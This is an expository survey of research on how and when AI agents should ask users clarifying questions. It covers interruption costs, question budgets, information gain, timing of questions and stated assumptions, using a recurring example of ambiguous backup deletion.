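The difference between one interruption and several was not statistically significant. If most of the harm does come from the first interruption, a second question asked at the same moment should carry a smaller penalty than the first. Dong and colleagues use a fixed penalty per question, which they describe as a simplification. Neither experiment involved questions from an AI agent, which may save the person from redoing work later, so the results can't be used to set the penalty for such questions.

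In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. When one conversation contained more questions, the annotators judged its questions more burdensome in 90.8% of their answers, but they judged the conversation as a whole more tiring in only 62.5%. Much of the remaining burden seemed to come from questions that weren't worth asking. In pairs with equal numbers of questions, a language model's rating of each question's value predicted which conversation the annotators found more tiring in 73.6% of answers that weren't ties. The length of the questions predicted this in 56.7%, little better than chance. However, the annotators were only reading the conversations, and someone who has to answer the questions in the middle of other work may feel differently.

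### Telling an agent that the user is busy

*LHAW* tested whether agents ask fewer questions when told that asking is costly. The researchers made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing test sets by removing one or two pieces of information from each. They kept versions in which agents always failed, results varied, or agents reliably worked out what was missing. The agents could question a simulated user who had the original instructions.

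On the 100 versions from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 32 percentage points more tasks when they could ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked far more of them. It asked in 97% of runs and averaged 1.73 questions in those runs, while Sonnet asked in 73% and averaged 1.11. The researchers divided the improvement by the total number of questions, which gave 0.07 points per question for GPT-5.2 and 0.17 for Sonnet.

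This ratio can make an agent that asks too few questions look better than it is, because it leaves out useful questions the agent never asked. On tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, Gemini 3 Pro asked questions in only 18% of runs and had the best ratio, 0.24, and its success rate rose by 4.8 points. GPT-5.2 had a ratio of only 0.04, but its success rate rose more, by 6.5 points.

To vary how disruptive a question would seem, the researchers added a note about the user to Sonnet's instructions. One note described a supervisor sitting with the agent, waiting to answer, and told it not to guess. Another described a user busy with other tasks but available. A third described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The table shows the results over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, with progress measured by the share of intermediate checks the agent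 passed.

| Note about the user | Questions | Gain in progress (points) | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Sonnet responded to both notes in the expected direction. Compared with no note, the supervisor note led Sonnet to ask 80 more questions and score 2.3 points higher, a gain of about 0.03 points per extra question. Most of those questions were probably not worth asking unless the supervisor's time had almost no value. With the executive note, Sonnet asked 62 fewer questions and scored 6.6 points lower, a loss of about 0.11 points per question dropped. That is close to the average gain from all the questions it asked without a note, so Sonnet did not mainly drop its least useful questions when it believed the user was busy.

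The notes also included instructions on whether to guess, so they don't isolate the effect of cost. They gave no figure for the cost of a question, and the researchers leave measuring that cost and combining it with the value of the answer to future work.

### A limit on questions and a price for attention

Zhang and colleagues put a number on that cost. They scored every question that an agent chose to ask in customer-service conversations, leaving out exchanges that the company's rules required, such as identity checks. Each question costs one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking. A language model rates ease of reading, r, from 0 to 20 and the value of the question, v, from 0 to 10:

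cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Suppose an agent proposes a replacement product that only the customer can approve, and the ratings are r = 16 and v = 9. The question costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 units. If the agent instead asks a customer with only one order to confirm which order they mean, v might be 2, and an equally readable question would cost 2.0 units.

The researchers add up these costs to get the attention cost A of the whole conversation, and compare it with the task reward R, which runs from 0 to 1:

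utility = R − λA

λ (lambda) is the amount of reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. At λ = 0.03, the question about the replacement must raise the reward by more than 0.039 to be worth asking, and the question about the only order must raise it by more than 0.06.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. They compared unlimited questions with an "interruption budget", a maximum number of questions per task. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, but they could earn most of that reward without asking anything. They kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the additional reward that came from asking under the three limits.

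Questions beyond a limit of three added only about 1.8 percentage points of reward per unit of user attention, so the break-even value of λ is about 0.02. The limit benefits only users who would give up more than about two points of reward to save a unit of attention. A developer can use this threshold without knowing exactly how much any user values their attention.

The best limit on questions also depends on the model. On the telecom tasks with unlimited questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. At λ = 0.03, the three models that gained most per unit of cost did best with two or three questions, while the other five did best with one. A strict limit for every model would therefore block some of the best questions as well as poor ones.

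Telling agents to ask questions sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%, less than a limit did. When agents with a limit also checked each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said, the attention cost was 12.7% lower than with the same limit alone, with little loss of reward.

Limits worked less well on research tasks where the user held between 2 and 20 hidden clues. They reduced the attention cost by only 15.6% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points, so at λ = 0.03 they were no better than unlimited questions. A limit suits tasks in which the agent needs a few answers, but it can keep the agent from learning enough when it needs many.

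### Several agents sharing one person's attention

An agent's question can delay other agents that are waiting for the same person. Wang and colleagues model this with several tasks, each with its own agent and one missing piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

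Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. In one of their examples, there is a 60% chance that the answer is there and a 50% chance that a search will find it if it is. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success, but after five failures the next has only about a 2% chance. A search costs 0.1, answering costs the person 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the person is available half the time. An agent with no other work should ask at once if interrupting the person costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three failed searches if it costs 8.

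Having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask sooner. An agent with nothing else to do should sometimes search first, because waiting for a reply wastes its time. If it has other useful work, it can send the question and do that work while it waits. In another of the paper's examples, when the agent is given one unit of other work, the probability that the person has to answer a question rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the policy still has the lowest total cost. An agent that asks more often may therefore be using the person's time well.

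When several agents rely on the same person, the downside of asking a question includes the delay to the other agents' questions. Suppose two agents cannot continue until the person replies, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first. If the person is available half the time, the other agent waits two extra periods on average, for a penalty of 2. Wang and colleagues call this the pairwise price of shared attention.

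A new task can reverse the best order for two existing ones. In the paper's example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If task C arrives and only the person can answer it, they should start with B, because A's agent can search the records in the meantime. If the search succeeds, the person is free to answer C. Scoring each task separately therefore can't produce the right order in both cases.

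The policy that Wang and colleagues built from these pairwise prices had a cost that was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible in 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most important task and 29% less than searching once before every question. Much of that saving comes from handling each task sensibly. Compared with a policy that did so but ignored the other agents, it cost 2.3% less in simulations with four tasks and 12.1% less in simulations with 48.

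They also tried the policy with agents running on GPT-6.1-Sol, which had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with ignoring the other agents. There were only ten sets of tasks and the saving varied widely among them, but the average was close to the 9.4% that the model predicted. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the policy saved nothing. Someone who supervises one or two agents and replies promptly has little need for it.

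The model covers the choice between asking for missing information and looking for it elsewhere, and it assumes that any answer the agent gets is correct. Its agents never act without that information, so the model can't be used to decide whether an agent should delete the backups based on a guess.

### When beliefs and prices are wrong

An agent that applies the rule relies on its own probabilities, and a small error in them can cause a large loss when the stakes are high. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.995 to the laptop copies being the right set, but is right in only 90% of such cases. It calculates that deleting is worth 8.95, more than the 8 for asking, when deleting is actually worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. With the date format, an agent that assigns 0.8 to its guess and is right 70% of the time loses only 0.1 by guessing, because guessing is actually worth 7.9 and asking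 is worth 8.

Confidence near the threshold for deletion is also hard to check. On average, an agent that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake in 100 cases and one that is right 98% of the time makes two, so a developer would need many more than 100 cases to tell them apart. The models that Dong and colleagues tested were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals and less so when diagnosing diseases, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

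Zhang and colleagues adapted a rule from Dong and colleagues into a check on whether to ask a question. Under the same limit on questions, three GPT models that used the check had the same attention cost as agents without it but earned 4.6 fewer points of reward. However, the check set a threshold for how much the agent expected to learn about the user's needs, while the original rule is based on how much the answer would improve the outcome. The result is therefore evidence against the check more than against the rule. It suggests that a model's estimate of what it will learn is a weak basis for choosing questions.

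The rule also depends on the user giving the right answer. If the user names the wrong set of backups one time in twenty and the agent always deletes what they name, asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 − 2 = −2.5, which is worse than leaving both sets alone. And if the agent never thought of the snapshots, it gives the laptop copies a probability of 1 and sees no value in asking which set to delete.

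The exact penalty for taking up the user's attention matters less when a mistake would be serious. If the agent is 80% sure which backups to delete, asking is the best option at any penalty below 10. The estimate of the damage can also be rough, because at the same confidence and a penalty of 2, asking beats deleting as long as deleting the wrong set does any net harm. For the date format, the decision changes at a penalty of 1.4, which is close to the assumed 2, so the agent could easily get it wrong. But if the true penalty were 1, guessing would be worth 8.6 and asking 9, so guessing would lose only 0.4.

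A developer can therefore tolerate a rough estimate of how much a question disrupts the user more easily than an agent's overconfidence about a destructive action. It makes sense to let users limit minor questions, much as LookOut let them set its thresholds, without letting that limit block a question about deleting their files.

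## Choosing what to ask and when

When asking is worthwhile, the agent still has to choose a question. For the old backups, it could ask which set to delete, whether the user still has the laptop, or what they mean by "old". It also has to choose when to ask, since an answer that arrives after the deletion is useless. Methods for comparing questions usually start by estimating how much uncertainty an answer would remove.

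### Expected information gain

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If an agent gives each possible meaning of a request a probability p, the entropy H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the meanings. It is zero when the agent is certain and one bit when two meanings are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question Q is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer:

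EIG(Q) = H(G) − Σ P(a) H(G | a)

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats expected information gain as the ideal standard for an agent's questions. A question's expected information gain is H(G) − Σₐ P(a) H(G | a), where G is the user's goal, H(G) is the entropy of that goal before the question, P(a) is the probability that the user gives answer a, and H(G | a) is the entropy that remains after that answer.

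Suppose "remove the old backups" means the laptop copies with a probability of 50%, the snapshots with 25% and both sets with 25%. The entropy is 1.5 bits, and the agent is considering two questions:

- "Do you want to keep the snapshots?" A yes leaves only the laptop copies, with an entropy of zero. A no leaves the snapshots alone or both sets, equally likely, with an entropy of one bit. Each answer has a 50% chance, so the average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits and the question gains one bit.
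- "Are you trying to free up disk space?" The user would say yes whichever set they meant. The probabilities stay the same and the question gains nothing.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) explains the difference by how a question divides the candidate solutions into groups, one for each answer. If each candidate is consistent with only one answer, the gain is largest when the groups are equally probable. The best yes-no question therefore splits the probability in half, as the first question does here.

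An agent can't calculate the gain exactly for requests in ordinary language, because it would have to consider every goal the user might have and every possible reply. Deng and colleagues measure the gain after a simulated user replies, as the increase in the probability the model assigns to the true goal. They use this increase to train a model that asks questions. The simulated user gives details only when asked a specific, relevant question. If it revealed everything when the agent asked "Can you tell me more?", that question would score as well as any other.

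### Information that changes no action

The question with the largest information gain may not be the most useful one. Suppose the agent is 97% sure which backups to delete and has no idea which of two date formats the user prefers in its report. Asking about the format gains one bit, and asking about the backups gains only 0.19 bits. But if, as in the earlier example, a right choice is worth 10, using the wrong format 3 and deleting the wrong backups −200, then knowing the format would improve the expected outcome by 3.5, and knowing which backups to delete would improve it by 6.3.

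Suppose any of eight programs is equally likely to have made the backups. An agent that asks which one did will learn three bits of information, but the answer doesn't help if the agent would delete the same files regardless.

*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that judging questions by the decisions they improve doesn't directly cover conversations where information is worth having before anyone has specified a decision. Agents with a task to finish rarely have such conversations.

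*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a test, Ask2Decide, that distinguishes informative questions from useful ones. Each task is an optimisation problem with some facts that only the user knows. A solver calculates how much worse the plan could turn out if a fact stayed hidden, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. The test also contains control facts that leave the best plan unchanged, so an agent that asks about them wastes the user's time.

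### Finding the one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether language models can pick the right question when a single answer would complete the problem. For example, given "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?", the model should ask how many she had at first. The model chooses from a list of questions, so the researchers can check its choice against a known answer.

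In the logic part, the model receives rules about a person called Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and some facts about her. It must find the one further fact that would show whether she has some other property. In the planning part, it sees part of an arrangement of blocks and must find the shortest sequence of moves to a target arrangement. Some planning problems need no question, because the shortest sequence is the same however the unseen blocks are arranged. The lists average 38 options in the logic part and 46 in the planning part.

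The table shows how often four models chose correctly without worked examples or instructions to reason step by step. The maths problems came in words and as equations.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in words | Maths as equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
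| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% | 96.7% |

The best logic and planning scores are far above chance, but a conventional search program that explored up to ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models found the underlying problems too hard. They restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. Gemini's score stayed at 37.4% in the logic part and rose from 47.3% to 53.8% in the planning part. The logic result is weaker evidence because those problems have true-or-false answers and a model had to solve only one of several completed versions, so it could qualify by guessing. A correct plan is much harder to guess, and Gemini still chose the wrong question for 46% of the planning problems it had solved. A model that can solve a problem evidently can't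 always tell what is missing from it.

These results cover models up to March 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the logic and planning parts on newer ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reuses the maths problems, but it tests whether models hold back from answering, which they can do without knowing what to ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) comes closer to a rerun, testing models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems that may lack several facts. The models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time. But when they could ask for up to four facts, no model named exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems missing two facts, or 20% of problems missing three. This measure is strict, since one unnecessary request counts as a failure.

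QuestBench also supplies the questions that an agent would otherwise have to word itself. *MIRA-Math* (2026) has the model write its own requests, and a request succeeds only if it is precise enough for another model, which holds the missing value, to accept it. Wording a question may be less difficult than deciding to ask one. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), when reasoning models asked about incomplete maths problems, they mostly asked about the right gap, but they asked less often as the problems became harder.

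### Questions that users can answer

Real tasks often lack several pieces of information, and the user may not have them all. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied both problems in software work. They read experts' notes on 112 badly underspecified GitHub issues and sorted the missing information into six categories. They then removed up to three categories at a time from other issues and ran a coding agent on 700 of the resulting issues. Removing this information lowered the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%.

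To estimate how much each category mattered, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted success from the categories present. They divided the prediction among the categories using Shapley values, a method for sharing out a joint effect. The next table gives each category's share of the total and how often GPT-5 and CLARITI, a small model the researchers trained to ask questions, asked about it.

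| Missing information | Share of estimated effect | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and other signs of the failure | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and environment | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
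| External references | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

An error message probably helps because it can point the agent to the file or line where the program failed. The confidence intervals overlap, though, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the ranking as a tendency. They also argue that the information people omit most often isn't what agents need most, but their figures conflict. In the text, 65% of the issues lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, while their table of categories swaps the two figures. If the table is right, the most important information is also missing most often.

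A question about an important gap is still useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see, copy or run, such as an error trace, the Python version or the output of a test command. Unanswerable ones were about the program's internal workings or the "optimal" version of a package. As the number of questions grew, the share that users could answer fell and the agent's success levelled off.

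CLARITI has 8 billion parameters, and its training rewarded questions that were answerable and about important categories. On 250 issues, the coding agent succeeded 22.4% of the time with no questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's and 36.8% with CLARITI's, compared with 41.6% when it had the full issue. The two models' questions helped about equally, since the difference is only three issues, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. For a bug in a documentation tool's PDF output, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example and the software versions. GPT-5 also asked whether unwanted gaps in the PDF came from explicit spaces or from the typesetting system's spacing, which someone reporting the bug is unlikely to know.

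When CLARITI was trained without the reward for answerable questions, only about 37% of its questions were answerable and success fell to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the drop to useless exchanges cluttering the coding agent's input. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano's questions were also answerable only about 37% of the time, and it still achieved 29.6%. GPT-5 played the user in these tests and could see the full issue, whereas a real user might know more than they wrote down or be unable to find an error log.

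### Searching when only the user knows

An agent can also look for the answer itself, but some answers are known only to the user. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) tests this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions that an agent must answer by searching the web in several steps. The questions are mainly in Chinese and contain 463 deliberate ambiguities. One question was originally about a video game by the studio Pathea that had won the bronze prize at a particular awards event. The altered version says only that the game "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. A simulated user names the prize if the agent asks. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find its publisher and carry on, with no sign of the mistake.

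Other questions leave the date or the standard of comparison open, or contain a false statement. Agents tended to notice false statements more easily, probably because search results contradicted them, which doesn't happen when two games both fit the question.

Tao and colleagues compared how nine models handled 146 ambiguous steps that all of them had reached. Agents were right 56.5% of the time when they guessed after at most three searches and 51.9% of the time when they guessed after more than three, with eight of the nine models less accurate in the second case. When agents searched and then asked, they were right 93.4% of the time.

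According to the researchers, an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates but doesn't ask the user to clarify. More searching can't settle the matter, because the web can show that both games won awards but not which one the user had in mind. The figures don't prove that extra searches made the guesses worse, because the agents chose when to search and probably searched longest at the hardest steps. The high success rate after asking also depends on a user who always has the right clue.

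Asking after a search was common in some models and rare in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it at 54.8% of the ambiguous steps and Hunyuan 3.0 at 22.6%. At another 52.7%, Hunyuan guessed after more than three searches. Warning the agents about possible ambiguity raised the average share of whole questions they answered correctly only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often after the warning, but its score fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Without the warning, almost all of Qwen3.6-Max's questions were on target, but it asked fewer than 20 in the whole test.

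### How quickly an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of timing separately from agents' ability to ask. Agents worked on 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and could not ask questions. Instead, a message from the user supplied the missing information, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." It arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. For comparison, other runs had the full instructions from the start or never received the missing information.

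Each model attempted each task three times, and the table shows the share of task-model combinations in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Input" means the source or location of the data. MCP-Atlas tests tool use and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

| Test and missing information | Never told | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Told at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
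| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about the input stays useful until about halfway. The MCP-Atlas figures support the first claim better than the second. Learning the goal at 10% raised success by 38 points, while learning it at 30% raised it by only 10. The gain from learning the input fell by about the same proportion, from 13 points to 3.

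The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the kind of information. On SWE-Bench Pro, every kind of information in the table still helped at 90%, contrary to the paper's summary that waiting past the midpoint is worse than never asking. Code may be easier to revise than the short chains of tool calls in MCP-Atlas, where one wrong choice at the start can ruin every later step. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations, so small differences between columns mean little. The small samples probably also explain why some agents did better with a message at 10% than with full instructions, though the separate message may also have been more noticeable.

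Other results were less informative. On MCP-Atlas, agents succeeded 12% of the time whether they were told a constraint at the start or never told it, so those tasks could not show whether timing matters. Too few tasks were missing background knowledge, which the paper calls context, to support a firm conclusion. In TheAgentCompany's simulated workplace, agents succeeded so rarely even with full instructions that the timing of information about goals made no clear difference.

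The researchers explain the decline by commitment, the share C(t) of the actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. If agents can't undo those actions, the value V of the information has an upper limit:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

If learning the file format at the start would raise success by 40 points, and half the actions so far depended on it, learning it now can add at most 20 points. In one MCP-Atlas task, agents assumed the user wanted JSON, but the user wanted a CSV file for a spreadsheet. Agents told the format 10% of the way through the task produced the right file. By 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished the wrong file.

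When agents weren't told where the data was, they could sometimes make up for it by exploring the database. Constraints can be awkward to apply late. In a budget task, agents learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors when they converted the figures they had already written.

### When agents ask of their own accord

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions in 100 sessions each on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and on average first did so 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have asked even less without those lines.

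The researchers judge that these questions came too late to help with missing goals. They base this on the decline they saw in MCP-Atlas, since timing had no clear effect for missing goals in TheAgentCompany. Claude also completed more sessions than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), despite asking later and less often. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show which one asked better questions.

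### One batch or several questions

The MCP-Atlas results support asking about the goal before starting work. An agent with several such questions can put them in one message, so the user can answer them together and then turn to something else.

A batch of questions may include some that an earlier answer would have made unnecessary. If the user says that "old backups" means the laptop copies, the agent needn't ask how many months of snapshots to keep. An answer can also suggest a better question. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, models with a fixed number of requests often obtained more of the information they needed when they spread the requests over several turns. The tasks were reasoning problems, and spreading out the requests didn't interrupt anyone's work.

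A reasonable compromise is for the agent to begin with a single batch of questions whose answers affect most of the work and don't depend on one another. It can save the rest until it needs the answers, since some may turn out to be unnecessary. Some gaps appear only during the work, and the code repair results suggest that a late question can still be worth asking when the agent can revise what it has done.

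### Menus and open questions

A menu is quick to answer, and it lets the agent work out in advance what it would do after each reply, as in the method of Dong and colleagues. But the number of options limits how much the agent can learn. It can get at most one bit from a yes-no question and at most two from a menu with four options.

An open question is useful when the agent doesn't know what the options are, because the user can mention something the agent hadn't considered. Open questions take more effort to answer, and a vague one such as "Can you provide more details?" leaves the user to work out what the agent needs. A request for the exact error message is also open, but the user knows what to send.

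No study seems to have directly tested which question format works better for people who use agents. There is a strong case for offering a menu when the agent has found a few definite candidates, as long as the user can also reply "something else". But a menu can influence which option the user picks, and this matters more when they had no preference beforehand.

### Looking for the answer first

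Searching first can make a question unnecessary, and even an unsuccessful search may help the agent ask a better one. An agent that has found both of Pathea's games can ask which one the user means, whereas before searching it could only ask for more detail about the award. DiscoBench can't show how much this helps, because agents almost never asked before searching.

Searching for an answer before asking the user makes more sense for recorded facts, such as the location of a database, than for preferences. Searching takes time, and if the agent keeps working on a guess in the meantime, the answer may come too late to be much use. When the goal is missing, the agent can make a few quick checks that change nothing, such as listing folders or reading earlier messages, and then ask before starting work that depends on the answer.

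## Acting without an answer: stated assumptions and the least drastic option

An agent that has listed the folders and read the earlier messages may still not know which old backups the user means, and the user may be asleep or in a meeting and unable to answer. Other questions, such as which date format to use in a summary, aren't worth asking. In both cases the agent has to continue without an answer. It can limit the harm of a wrong guess by telling the user what it assumed, so that they can correct it, and by choosing a step that does little damage whichever way the user meant the request.

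### What a stated assumption should contain

An agent that reports "I removed the old backups" only repeats the user's words and leaves its assumption unstated. "I took 'old backups' to mean the year-old snapshots" is better, but a user who has forgotten about the laptop copies would see nothing wrong with it. The agent would be more helpful if it added that it left the laptop copies alone and can restore the snapshots until Friday. The user would then know that there was a choice and how long they have to change it.

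According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the latest revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user comparing job offers. The model may rely on a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. The user may have changed their mind or forgotten that they mentioned it. If they saw only a ranking of the offers, they couldn't tell that working hours had determined the order.

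An agent can't list everything it takes for granted, and a long list of assumptions would make the important ones hard to find. The reasoning about when to ask suggests that the agent should state an assumption if a different reading of the task would have changed what it did, and should start with the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong.

### Time for the user to object

A stated assumption is less work for the user than a question, because the user can ignore it if it is right. An agent producing a draft or a table can state its assumptions in the final message, but an agent emailing a customer needs to state them to the user before it sends the email.

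Stated assumptions are least reliable when the user is away. Someone who hasn't answered a question probably won't read a stated assumption either, so the agent should rely on one only if the user can still reverse the action when they return.

Suppose again that the agent is 80% sure the user means the laptop copies, that deleting the right set is worth 10, and that deleting the wrong set is worth −200. The agent states its assumption and deletes the laptop copies. If it is wrong, let c be the probability that the user notices while the files are still recoverable, and suppose that this outcome is worth 7 once the agent has put things right. The expected value is

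0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (7c − 200(1 − c)) = 41.4c − 32

Leaving both sets alone is worth 0, so deleting is better only if c is above about 0.77. It may be that high if the user reads messages every evening and the system keeps deleted files for a month, but not if the user is on holiday and the system erases files at once. With the date format, a wrong guess is still worth 3, so a short statement of the assumption is worthwhile even if the user only occasionally reads it.

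The agent can also gain time by announcing that it will delete the files on Friday unless it hears otherwise. This treats silence as agreement, which is reasonable for a change the user can easily reverse but risky for a deletion, because the user may not have seen the message.

### How often research agents state their assumptions

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* measured how often agents do this when they research a question and write a report. The first step was to learn what people omit from their queries. Three junior researchers used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks, rewriting each query until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query added information. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked a limit on scope (such as a time period or population), 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. DR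 Tulu couldn't take follow-up messages, so every correction required a new report.

The researchers then created 1,922 altered queries by removing the same kinds of information from queries in three existing tests. They ran these on DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, two fairly small models trained for research, and on GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. The agents' instructions didn't mention that a query might be incomplete.

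A language model classified each response as asking a question, stating an assumption or showing no awareness of a gap. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The table gives the results for queries from which the researchers had removed every scope limit, technical term and preference.

| Agent | Test | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
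| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
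| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Agents usually gave no sign that information was missing, even when a query had lost most of its detail. Only GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions with any regularity, and it did so in at most 2.1% of runs when only the scope or only a preference was missing. How often agents stated an assumption depended on the test as well as the agent. DR Tulu did so four times as often on DeepResearch Bench as on ResearchQA, so a single overall rate would mean little.

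The missing information made the reports much less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report against the original query, and removing all three kinds of detail lowered the average scores by 26% to 65%. Yet the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before. One original query was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A user who checked the references would have found no sign that the agent had answered a different question.

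The study tested four conditions, one for each of three kinds of missing detail and one with all three missing. In three of the four, reports that stated assumptions lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of anything missing. The researchers suggest that agents overlooked the milder gaps, where they could guess well anyway, and recognised the more serious ones, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse.

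The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. Nobody had a chance to do so here. For example, one query asked how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap prey. When the altered query had only "a fungus" in place of the name, DR Tulu wrote that it would cover two kinds of system, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user who read that would have known to name the species.

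The researchers advise users to state the scope and use precise technical terms, because leaving out preferences did less harm. Huang and colleagues, who tested agents on practical tasks, advise stating constraints first. Each recommendation suits a different kind of work. A research agent that misses a detail wastes the user's time, while an agent with access to files and accounts can do damage if the user leaves out a constraint.

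### OpenAI's guidance on unclear intent

OpenAI added a principle on controlling and communicating side effects to the *Model Spec* in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The 27 October 2025 version has detailed guidance on what an assistant should do when it doesn't know what the user wants.

When the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. A robust answer is useful under several readings. The assistant should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions.

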